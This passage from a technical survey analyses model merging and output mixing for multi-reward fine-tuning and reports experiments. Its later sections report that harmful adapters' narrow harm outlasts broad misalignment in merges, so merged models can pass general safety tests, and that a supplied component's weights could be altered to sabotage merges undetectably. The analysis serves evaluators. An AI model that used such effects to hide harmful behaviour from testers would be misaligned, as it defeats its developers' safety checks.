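| Average of the two implicit rewards (β = 1) | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Whole-response mixing | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Token-level mixing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whole-response mixing takes the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities for each response, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.15 for each response that starts with B. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives B a total of 0.375. Token-level mixing gives B 0.5, because both models have the same probabilities for the first token, and then splits that 0.5 evenly between C and D.

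The average reward favours A, because any response that starts with B scores badly on one model's reward or the other's. Token-level mixing does not reflect this preference. In this example, its output is identical to the reference model's, as if neither component had been trained.

Each component's probability for B reflects the reward available if that component also writes the rest. The first component would usually follow B with C and the second with D, so B is as good as A under either component. But a mix of the two can't follow B with both C and D.

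For the general case, let Z be the number by which the system divides at a given prefix (the prompt and the text so far). It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the weighted product of the components' probabilities. Multiplying the token-level probabilities along a response gives:

token-level probability of y = π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ / (product of Z over the prefixes of y)

The implicit reward therefore equals the weighted sum of rewards plus an extra term of −β log Z at every prefix. With positive weights, Z is 1 when the components agree and less than 1 when they don't, so the extra term is a bonus that grows with their disagreement. After B in the example, Z is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and −log 0.6 = 0.51 exactly cancels the average reward of −0.51. If one of two components has a negative weight, the extra term penalizes disagreement instead.

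Small disagreements add up over a long response. If Z is 0.99 at each of 200 tokens, the bonus totals 2.0, which raises the response's probability by a factor of about 7.5 relative to a response on which the components agree throughout. Only differences in the bonus matter, because a bonus that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. The distortion should be largest when the components disagree on some possible answers but not others, as when a helpfulness component and a safety component would both produce a plain refusal but would continue a partial answer in opposite ways.

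Multi-objective decoding always chooses the top token, which avoids calculating Z but still doesn't account for the tokens that follow. If both models in the example gave B a probability of 0.55, the system would choose B, even though the weighted product is 0.45 for A and 0.165 for either response that starts with B. Shi and colleagues list token-level decoding among their method's limitations.

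Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the effect on real text. To find people who were both physicists and authors, they mixed two components, each of which was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a different prompt: "My favorite physicist is" or "My favorite author is". They scored 200 generated completions under whole-response and token-level mixing, and compared the scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gave the same completions after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-response mixing and 0.090 for token-level mixing, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Token-level mixing gave overly high scores to bland completions such as "a great guy", which open with words that suit either prompt, and too low a score to "Carl Sagan". The test used one pair of prompts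 on one old model, and the components differed only in their prompts, so the effect may differ in size for fine-tuned components.

### Correcting the difference

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) studies the same problem in robot control. It combines two skills by averaging their estimates of future reward, which is equivalent to multiplying their action probabilities. It proves an upper limit on the resulting loss, and this limit shrinks as the skills' action probabilities become more alike. Skills that always choose a single action do worst, because the divergence between their action probabilities is infinite unless the skills are identical. By the same reasoning, language models that have become nearly deterministic through heavy training should be harder to mix than lightly tuned ones.

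In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) call the uncorrected method optimistic because it assumes that both skills can earn their full reward at once. They derive the exact correction, which subtracts from each action's score a measure of how much the components will disagree after that action. In the token example, the correction is 0 for A and 0.51 for B, which lowers B's probability from 0.5 to 0.375. The corrected method matched or beat the alternatives on their simulated control tasks. But a separate network has to learn the correction, which becomes much harder with more than two components.

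Chan and colleagues avoid that training by using sequential Monte Carlo, which works on several partial responses at once:

1. Extend each partial response by one token, drawn from the token-level mix.
2. Multiply that response's score by Z, the factor that the token-level rescaling removed.
3. When the scores become very uneven, redraw the set, copying high-scoring responses and dropping low-scoring ones.

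In the example, multiplying the scores of responses that start with B by 0.6 restores the right proportions. The output approaches whole-response mixing as the number of partial responses grows. The researchers used 10, each of which needs its own predictions from every component.

A third option is to change the training objective so that token-level mixing is exact by definition. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do this for image generators, which build a picture over many small steps. Their objective scores each step by how much it would improve the final reward if the original model completed the remaining steps, and it applies a KL penalty at every step. Because the scores for every component are based on the same model completing the image, mixing the components step by step is exact. This guarantee doesn't cover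 models trained in the ordinary way.

### When components don't fit the assumptions

If the components come from different reference models, the powers of π₀ no longer combine into one, and the mix is optimal relative to a weighted product of all the reference models. This corresponds to the exact solution that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) seeks for training one model on a single reward with penalties toward several references. The mix appears to have extra rewards when measured against any one reference. For example, if one component started from a chat model that already gave long answers, the mix inherits some of that preference for length even if no one rewarded it during fine-tuning.

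Shi and colleagues tested a mix of this kind, made from a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models trained on comparisons between better and worse responses. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mix scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone, and it also did better on reasoning and toxicity. With roughly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, below all three components, although one of the two reasoning scores was higher than any component's. The weighted-sum formula doesn't predict such a drop from the weights alone.

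A developer can remove the unwanted preferences by dividing each component's probabilities by those of its own reference model, mixing the results, and multiplying by the probabilities of one chosen base model. Proxy-tuning, an earlier method that the paper explains with the same algebra, uses this to apply what a small model learned in fine-tuning to a much larger one. The developer needs access to every reference model, and the method doesn't solve the token-level problem.

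Real components are also never perfectly optimal for their training rewards. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss at 2 · exp(C) · L, in units of β. L is the largest gap between the log-probability a component gives any response and the one perfect training would have produced, and C limits how far the components can be from the reference model. They argue that both should be small in practice. But L is measured over whole responses, so an error of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens. With C = 3, the bound is then about 400, too large to guarantee anything useful. L must also account for responses that the components would almost never write.

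A weaker statement holds however the components were trained. If they have full support and share a reference model, the implicit reward of a whole-response mix is the weighted sum of their implicit rewards, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The mix therefore combines what the components learned, including their mistakes. For example, if a component learned to prefer confident wording because its reward model scored that wording higher, the mix inherits the preference in proportion to the component's weight. The result also applies to components trained only on example responses, which have an implicit reward but no explicit one.

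The derivation also depends on the penalty developers used in training. Other measures of divergence lead to other mixing rules, and without a penalty, no rule works in general. Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible responses. Each component always gives the response that its own reward scores highest, which the other component's reward scores at −1. Of the remaining two responses, one is a compromise that scores 0.5 under both rewards, and the other scores 0 under both. Both components give these two responses zero probability, so their probabilities can't be used to identify the compromise. The KL penalty solves this by making each component keep some probability on every response, in proportion to how good it is.

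### Averaging probabilities

Some systems average the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. For whole responses, this is equivalent to picking one component at random, with chances equal to the mixing weights, and using it to generate the entire response. Such a mix doesn't optimize a weighted sum of the rewards. Its implicit reward is closer to the highest of the components' implicit rewards than to their average, because a response stays probable if even one component gives it a high probability.

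The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms matters most when one component is meant to act as a veto. Suppose one component gives a harmful response a probability of 0.2 and a safety-trained component gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives about 0.1, while averaging the logarithms gives about 0.0045 before rescaling.

Chan and colleagues describe the two rules in terms of KL divergence. The product minimizes the weighted sum of KL(π ‖ πᵢ), which penalizes the mix for producing text to which any component assigns low probability. The plain average minimizes the weighted sum of KL(πᵢ ‖ π), which penalizes the mix for assigning low probability to text that any component is likely to produce. They also point out that the expected accuracy of a whole-response average is the weighted average of the components' accuracies, so it can't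 exceed that of the best component. The same is true of any reward, including the weighted sum that the developer wants to maximize.

Products have no such ceiling. In tests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Chan and colleagues found that combining two models, or one model under two prompts, usually beat the better of the two on tasks such as arithmetic and writing database queries, though not on multiple-choice questions. The best rule overall took the lowest probability that any component gave each response, instead of multiplying or averaging, and then rescaled. With a shared reference model, that rule's implicit reward is the lowest of the components' implicit rewards, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so it optimizes that minimum rather than a weighted sum.

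## When does averaging weights optimise a weighted sum of rewards?

Averaging weights is less closely tied to the components' rewards than mixing outputs is. It exactly optimizes a weighted sum of rewards in a few special cases, and comes close when fine-tuning has changed the components only slightly. Otherwise, the merged model may not be the best model for any weighting of the rewards. How close it comes depends largely on curvature, or how quickly a reward's gradient changes as the model's weights change.

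### One training step

The simplest exact result is the one-step equivalence from Crisostomi's account of task vectors. Suppose each component starts from the reference model and takes one step of gradient descent, using all its training data at once. If Jᵢ is the average reward for component i and η is the step size, its task vector is η∇Jᵢ(θ₀). Adding the task vectors with mixing weights gives:

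θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ = θ₀ + η[λ₁∇J₁(θ₀) + λ₂∇J₂(θ₀)]

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on the reward λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂, so the mixing weights are also the reward weights. A KL penalty doesn't change this step, because the model starts at the reference model, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves this result for training losses and works out what happens in later steps. From the second step on, each component calculates its gradient at its own weights, while joint training calculates every gradient at the joint model's weights. This creates a gap between the merged model and the jointly trained one of roughly η² times a curvature term. For each task, this term is the curvature of its loss times the accumulated difference between the joint gradient and the task's own gradient. The gap is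 therefore largest when the losses curve sharply and the tasks' gradients point in different directions.

For simple feed-forward networks, Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the curvature term. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the limit on the gap about the same. The gap stays small when the training run is short overall.

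In experiments on seven image-classification benchmarks, merging components after a single pass through their data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The gradients from the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the gradient from the first pass (1 means the same direction). This suggests that the first pass largely determines the task vector. But an ordinary pass consists of many steps on small batches of data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

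It also doesn't cover Adam, the optimizer developers normally use for language models. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, which breaks the equivalence at the first step. Suppose that at one weight, the first reward has a gradient of 10 and the second has a gradient of −1. Adam's first step moves a weight by about η in the direction of its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. The two components therefore move by +η and −η, and adding their task vectors gives zero. Joint training on the sum of the rewards has a gradient of 9 at that weight and moves it by +η. Zhou and colleagues suggest treating Adam as an approximation to gradient descent, but in this example the approximation loses all information about which reward has the larger gradient.

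### The gap after full training

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derive a formula for the gap at the end of training. In its simplest form, each training run minimizes a loss ℓ plus half the squared distance from the reference model's weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

θᵢ − θ₀ = −∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ)

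θ_joint − θ₀ = −λ₁∇ℓ₁(θ_joint) − λ₂∇ℓ₂(θ_joint)

Multiplying each component's equation by its mixing weight, adding the results and subtracting them from the joint model's equation gives:

θ_joint − θ_merged = −λ₁[∇ℓ₁(θ_joint) − ∇ℓ₁(θ₁)] − λ₂[∇ℓ₂(θ_joint) − ∇ℓ₂(θ₂)]

Each bracket is a gradient mismatch, the difference between a loss's gradient at the joint model and its gradient at the component trained on that loss. For rewards, ℓᵢ is −Jᵢ. The formula is exact under its assumptions, but a developer can't use it to check a merge in advance, because it requires the joint model, which merging is meant to avoid training.

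The formula shows that merging should be accurate when the losses are nearly linear over the range of fine-tuning, or when the components end up close to the joint model. A loss with the same gradient everywhere has zero mismatch. Otherwise, the mismatch is approximately the curvature of the loss multiplied by the distance between the joint model and the component.

This derivation penalizes distance between weights, while reinforcement learning usually penalizes KL divergence. Near the reference model, however, the KL divergence is approximately ½τᵀFτ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in its weights. Daheim and colleagues' derivation allows a penalty of this form. Suppose that, over the range of fine-tuning, each reward has a constant gradient gᵢ. A component with penalty coefficient βᵢ then has the best possible task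 vector F⁻¹gᵢ/βᵢ, and adding two of these gives:

λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ = F⁻¹[(λ₁/β₁)g₁ + (λ₂/β₂)g₂]

This is the best task vector for the reward (λ₁/β₁)r₁ + (λ₂/β₂)r₂ with a penalty coefficient of 1. Whole-response output mixing has the same reward weights, so it optimizes the same weighted sum as averaging model weights when fine-tuning is light and nearly all the curvature comes from the KL penalty.

Daheim and colleagues tested how well gradient mismatch predicts errors using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that classifies text. They trained it on film reviews and then trained four copies on other sets of reviews and opinions. Merges with a smaller mismatch made fewer errors on test data. The table gives the accuracy of several merges, averaged over the five datasets.

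| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic at full strength | 91.8 |
| Plain average | 94.1 |
| Task arithmetic with mixing weights tuned on the test data | 94.4 |
| Merge corrected for estimated curvature | 94.5 |
| One model trained on all the data | 95.0 |

The best merge came within half a point of joint training, but this was an easy test. All five datasets involve classifying text as positive or negative, so there was little room for conflict between the components. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that two models have the same effective objective, since they can make the same number of errors on different examples.

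### Averaging weights as approximate output mixing

A language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the logits change approximately in proportion to the change in weights. When the mixing weights sum to 1, this gives:

logits(θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ≈ λ₁ logits(θ₁) + λ₂ logits(θ₂)

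Averaging logits gives the same probabilities as averaging log-probabilities, because the two averages differ only by a constant that normalisation removes. So to first order, averaging weights is the same as token-level output mixing.

Weight averaging should therefore also have token-level mixing's hidden bonus for disagreement. The bonus depends on the square of the differences between components, so it is small at any one token when the components are close, but it can add up over a long response. The error in the logit approximation also grows with the square of the weight changes.

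Shi and colleagues point out that the approximation is exact when the components differ only in a final layer that converts the network's internal values directly into logits. They also give a case where it fails completely. An attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices, Q and K. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But averaging the reversed matrices equally with the originals gives all zeros, and the layer can no longer tell tokens apart. Fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to reverse the signs, but someone who supplies a component could do it deliberately, and no test of that component's behaviour would detect the change.

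*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) offers the link to output mixing as one reason weight averaging works. In its tests on image-captioning models, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the weights but took twice the computation.

### The rewarded soups experiments

Rame and colleagues proposed weight averaging as a less compute-intensive substitute for joint training on several rewards. The developer trains one component per reward, all from the same initial model, and then chooses the mixing weights to suit each user.

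The method rests on two hypotheses that nobody has proved for real networks. The first is that, on each reward, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of its components' scores. If one component scores 1.0 for factual accuracy and the other scores 0.4, their equal merge should score at least 0.7. The second is that the possible merges cover the whole Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no model can improve on one reward without losing on another. If so, any weighted sum of the rewards has a merge that maximizes it, though that merge's mixing weights may differ from the reward weights.

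In the main language experiment, the researchers started from a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained two LoRA adapters to write summaries, one rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. They then merged the adapters in different proportions and compared the results with joint training runs that used different reward weights. They measured performance by hypervolume, the area between the scores a method can reach and an ideal point, so lower is better. Joint training did better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367 for merging), while merging did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186 for joint training). In both cases, the merged model's scores were above the straight line between the components' scores, as the first hypothesis requires.

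The results depended on how similar the rewards were. For image captions, merging matched joint training when the rewards were two measures of word overlap, and beat it when they were a more similar pair. Joint training did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. Merging also beat joint training for an image generator with two rewards for attractive pictures, but did worse after the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They expect merging to be less effective when rewards are directly opposed, because the components then move further apart.

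These experiments are good evidence that merging can score about as well as joint training when the rewards are compatible. They are weaker evidence that merged models are optimal, because joint training is only a stand-in for the true optimum, and merging did better than it on Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging sometimes does better because it also reduces noise from training. In the caption experiment, they also found that setting the mixing weights equal to the desired reward weights was close to the best choice. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of rewards on a small captioning model.

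### How curvature changes the reward weights

A model with a single parameter θ shows why mixing weights and reward weights can differ. Let the first reward be −2θ², which peaks at θ = 0 with curvature 4, and the second be −½(θ − 1)², which peaks at θ = 1 with curvature 1. If each component has reached its own optimum, their equal merge is at θ = 0.5, where the gradient is −2 for the first reward and +0.5 for the second. These cancel only if the second reward counts four times as much as the first, so the equal merge is optimal for reward weights of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

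The sharper reward counts for less because averaging doesn't account for how much each reward falls as the model moves away from its peak. Joint training on equally weighted rewards would settle at θ = 0.2, closer to the sharper peak. In general, the merge optimizes a sum in which each reward has a weight proportional to λᵢ/cᵢ, where cᵢ is its curvature. To weight the rewards equally in this example, a developer would need a mixing weight of 0.8 for the sharper reward and 0.2 for the other.

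If the models have only one weight, the merge always optimizes some weighted sum of the rewards, but if they have two, x and y, it may not optimize any. Suppose the first reward has curvature 4 along x and 1 along y, while the second has curvature 1 along x and 4 along y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| First component (best for the first reward) | 0 | 0 |
| Second component (best for the second reward) | 1 | 1 |
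| Equal merge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward weights that would make the merge's value optimal | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Best model for equal reward weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |

No single pair of reward weights fits both x and y. The merge scores −0.625 on each reward, while the model at (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.4 on each, so the merge doesn't maximise any weighted sum with positive weights. The same is true of every other mixture of the two components, since only the components are on the Pareto front. The merge still satisfies the first rewarded soups hypothesis, because it scores above the components' average of −1.25 on each reward. Satisfying that hypothesis therefore doesn't show that a merge is optimal.

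To an evaluator, such a merge could look like a model whose priorities change with the subject. If x mainly affected answers about code and y mainly affected answers about medicine, the evaluator would estimate reward weights of about 0.2 and 0.8 from tests on code, and about 0.8 and 0.2 from tests on medicine. Each estimate would predict new choices in its own subject but fail in the other, even though the developer used the same mixing weights throughout.

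This example may seem to contradict Rame and colleagues, who prove that their hypotheses approximately hold for quadratic rewards. The difference lies in what they assume about curvature. Their exact result requires each reward to curve equally in every direction, although one reward may curve more than the other. The single-weight example meets this condition trivially, and the two-weight example breaks it. For rewards whose curvature varies by direction, they prove only a limit on how far the best merge can fall short of the true optimum. When the reward weights are equal and each component beats the other by the same amount Δ on its own reward, the limit simplifies to:

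shortfall ≤ (Δ/4) · [(M − 1)/(M + 1)]²

M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. In the two-weight example, M is 4 and Δ is 2.5, so the limit is 0.225. The actual shortfall, from −0.4 to −0.625, equals this limit. The limit is about 3% of Δ when M is 2, 9% when M is 4 and 17% when M is 10, and it never exceeds 25%. A merge can therefore score close to the best possible model even if it isn't optimal for any weighted sum.

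These percentages are hard to apply to a real network. The proof assumes that the rewards are quadratic, each component has reached its peak, and the two rewards' curvatures line up along the same directions. M is a maximum over all directions, of which a language model has billions, so it could be very large even if most of them cause no trouble. The limit also covers only the total reward. A model that loses 3% of Δ might lose it evenly across situations or in a few that matter a lot.

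Methods that set a separate mixing weight at each position can solve the two-weight example. With exact curvatures, Fisher-weighted merging would give the first component a mixing weight of 80% for x and 20% for y, which produces the best model, (0.2, 0.8). Daheim and colleagues' corrected merge works on the same principle. In practice, both methods approximate the curvature and usually treat each weight separately, so they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

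### Training the components to be merged

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a similar example to argue that developers should choose the components' training rewards with the merge in mind. Their rewards are:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best models for these rewards are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so an equal merge is at (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. The best model for equal reward weights is at (2, −0.6), where the average reward is −2.6.

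Part of this loss of 0.9 comes from the choice of mixing weights. The best merge gives the first component a weight of 0.29 and the second 0.71. It lies at about (2.43, −0.43) and has an average reward of −2.86, so a search over mixing weights could recover about 0.64 of the loss. No choice of mixing weights can recover the remaining 0.26, because the best model isn't on the line between the components.

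Xie and colleagues solve this by training every component on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one component gets 40% of the first reward and 60% of the second, and the other gets the reverse. The best models for these two mixtures are much closer together, at about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Merging them equally gives a model at about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly the optimum for the equally weighted sum.

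The researchers tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave each component's main reward a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, chosen using short trial runs. In the table, higher hypervolume is better, the opposite of the convention in the rewarded soups experiments.

| Rewards to balance | One reward per component, weights averaged | One reward per component, outputs mixed | Mixed rewards per component, weights averaged |
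|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general quality of summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

The method also beat ordinary rewarded soups on a question-answering task with a smaller model, though by a smaller margin. The gains may not come only from the training rewards, because Xie and colleagues also moved their merged models 10 to 50% further from the reference model, which can raise reward scores by itself. They judged the results with reward models and GPT-4 and did no human evaluation.

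Mixed training rewards also make the mixing weights harder to interpret. Suppose one component was trained on a 60/40 split of two rewards and the other on a 40/60 split, and a user wants reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Solving for the mixing weights gives 2 and −1. The −1 reduces the second reward's share, but both rewards still count positively, even though a negative mixing weight would normally suggest that the developer was working against what the component had learned. An evaluator therefore needs to know what each component was trained on before inferring the developer's intentions from the mixing weights.

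### When the optimum is not among the merges

In the quadratic examples, the developer could sometimes reach the optimum by choosing better mixing weights. Shi and colleagues prove that this isn't always possible when training includes a divergence penalty. For KL divergence and most of the alternatives they consider, there are networks and rewards for which the best model for some weighted sum isn't among the merges with non-negative mixing weights that sum to 1.

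The example for KL divergence uses a two-layer network with three possible outputs. The reference model gives all three outputs the same probability, and β is 1. Each component has a reward of 1 for one output and 0 for the others, and it learns to give its own output a logit of 1. The network computes this logit by multiplying two weights, one from each layer, which both equal 1. Merging multiplies both weights by λᵢ, so the merged logit for output i is λᵢ².

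For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or the same values with a constant added to all three. Using the reward weights as mixing weights gives logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9. No other mixing weights work either, because the right logits require weights of at least 0, 0.577 and 0.816, which add up to 1.39, and mixing weights must add up to 1.

In this network, every merge except the reference model itself still optimizes some weighted sum of the rewards, but merging changes the balance of rewards and the strength of the penalty. The merge with logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9 is exactly optimal for reward weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, with a penalty coefficient of 1.8. Mixing weights of 0, 0.414 and 0.586 give the intended reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but with a penalty about 1.9 times as strong as intended. If the developer used task arithmetic, which doesn't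 require the mixing weights to sum to 1, mixing weights of 0, 0.577 and 0.816 would produce exactly the intended model.

The theorem establishes only that failures exist, so it gives no indication of how common or how large they are in language models. The squared mixing weights do reveal a general cause, since every deep network passes values through several layers and merging changes all of them at once. If two successive layers have reference weights W₁ and W₂ and fine-tuning changes them by D₁ and D₂, scaling the changes by λ gives:

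(W₂ + λD₂)(W₁ + λD₁) = W₂W₁ + λ(W₂D₁ + D₂W₁) + λ²D₂D₁

In the tiny network, the components learned everything from nothing, so only the λ² term remains. In a lightly fine-tuned language model, the changes are small compared with the reference weights, so the λ term dominates and averaging weights can approximate output mixing. Longer training or larger mixing weights make the λ² term more important. This may be why weight averaging failed in Shi and colleagues' test with mixing weights of 5 and −4, while output mixing did not.

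## What does merging do to the components' behaviours?

Merged models mostly inherit their components' behaviours, but rarely in proportion to the mixing weights. In experiments, a behaviour that every component has usually survives. A behaviour that only one component has may disappear well before that component's weight reaches zero, or it may dominate the merged model. Researchers have found much less evidence of merged models doing things that no component did. Evaluators need to know whether a merged model's behaviour is inherited or new, because testing the components can reveal only inherited behaviours in advance.

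### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training data. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions about boredom or marriage. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broad harmful behaviour.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether misalignment survives merging. They used four publicly released LoRA adapters, two for Qwen2.5-14B and two for Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, one adapter had learned bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. They had a language model judge the merged models' answers, then calculated the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

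They first merged the medical adapter with the financial one, which had different training data but produced the same broad misalignment. If a merge inherited misalignment in proportion to the mixing weights, its misalignment rate would be the weighted average of the two adapters' rates. The merges reached 83 to 96% of that average. The researchers then merged a harmful adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. For harmful partners, this is a percentage of the weighted average, and for benign partners, it is a percentage of the original harmful adapter's rate. The mixing weight is the partner's, so at 0.4 the original harmful adapter has a weight of 0.6.

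| Partner's mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, harmful partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the merged model inherits behaviour from its components. When two harmful adapters were merged, they had probably changed the model in similar ways, so averaging kept most of the change. Merging a harmful adapter equally with a benign one removed almost all of the broad misalignment, even though half of the harmful task vector remained.

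Merging reduced the narrow harm less than the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà measured narrow harm by setting the general questions in each adapter's own field, so a question about being bored became one about being bored in a hospital. When the benign partner had a weight of 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its narrow harm but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across all four adapters and seven mixing weights, significantly more of the narrow harm remained in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. The pattern was the same when the partner was a mathematics, retrieval or random adapter.

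Zhou and Rodolà argue that the narrow harm is stored more redundantly than the broad misalignment. When they deleted random entries from the harmful task vectors, without merging them with a partner, the narrow harm survived better in all 30 comparisons. Survival also depended on which entries they kept. Keeping the largest 25% of the Qwen adapter's changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random 25% preserved neither.

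A simpler effect may also make some behaviours fade more than others. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful medical answers from 0.1% to 95% and the rate of harmful general answers from 0.1% to 20%. Mixing the fine-tuned model's outputs with the reference model's, with a weight of 0.6 on the fine-tuned model, would shrink both changes to about 60% of their size on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate). The rates would fall to about 27% and 2.7%, which are 28% and 13% of their values before mixing. Harmful general answers would seem to have faded more, even though every implicit reward had shrunk by the same factor. Unequal fading therefore doesn't prove that the merged model weights the two behaviours differently from the original adapter.

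Whatever the cause, this is a serious problem for safety testing. A developer might merge a suspicious adapter with benign ones, ask general questions and find almost no misalignment, even though the model still often gives harmful medical advice. The broad misalignment that would have alerted the developer disappears before the narrow harm does. It is safer to also test the merged model on the subjects in each component's training data. The same problem can occur without merging. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), adding other data to the fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment but left the narrow harm at a similar level.

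The choice of merging rule affects how quickly both behaviours fade. With a weight of 0.1 on the benign partner, a plain weighted merge kept 85% of both the Qwen medical adapter's broad misalignment and its narrow harm. TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm. DARE preserved about as much as plain merging, while DARE combined with TIES removed nearly as much as TIES alone.

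Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA adapters, so nobody knows whether the narrow harm would also last longer if all the models' weights were merged. They wrote the financial questions themselves because no released set existed, and they regard the medical results as the main evidence. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of a second language model and a human annotator, but the human rated only 62 answers.

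### An ability that merging did not recreate

Joint training can produce abilities that none of the separately trained components has. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in words about another model's internal activations. One component learned to classify activations, and the other learned to answer questions about a model's system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A third oracle was trained on both tasks at once.

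The researchers tested all three on a task none of them had trained for. The oracle had to find a secret word that developers had fine-tuned a target model to conceal. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither component exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two components scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, whether the researchers used weighted sums, TIES or a direct attempt to approximate the joint model's weights. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words but 84% of its score on classification, after subtracting what guessing would achieve.

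The geometry of the task vectors helps explain the gap. Two task vectors that point in different directions define a plane, and every weighted merge of them lies in that plane, but the joint oracle's task vector does not. The closest point in the plane accounts for 37% of the joint vector's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Setting separate mixing weights for each module raised these shares only to 40% and 33%. The components' task vectors were almost at right angles to each other, so the rest of the joint vector was missing from them rather than cancelled out by merging.

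A vector outside the plane proves little by itself, because two training runs on the same data can also end at different weights. Zhou and Rodolà therefore tested what the part of the vector outside the plane did. The closest point in the plane scored 9.7% on the secret words. As they gradually added the outside part, the score rose almost linearly to 23.7%. The outside part alone scored zero on every word.

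Adding task vectors exactly matches joint training only when each model trains for a single step, and these oracles trained for far longer. In this case the merged model neither inherited the ability nor gained it through merging, so an evaluator can't assume that a merged model will behave like a jointly trained one. The evidence covers only one hidden-word task and two components, so it can't establish that merging never creates such abilities.

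### When one task vector is larger

In most of their misalignment experiments, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner adapter to match the harmful one's size, so that the mixing weights alone controlled how much each adapter contributed. They also merged adapters without rescaling, as a developer normally would. Merging with a mathematics adapter gave the usual pattern, but a weight of just 0.1 on a retrieval adapter removed both the broad and the narrow harm. The mixing weight can therefore be a poor guide to a component's influence.

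In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance between two safety behaviours. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small instruction-tuned model. One learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

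| | Correct harm level (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merge, linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge, SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Merge, TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merge, DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

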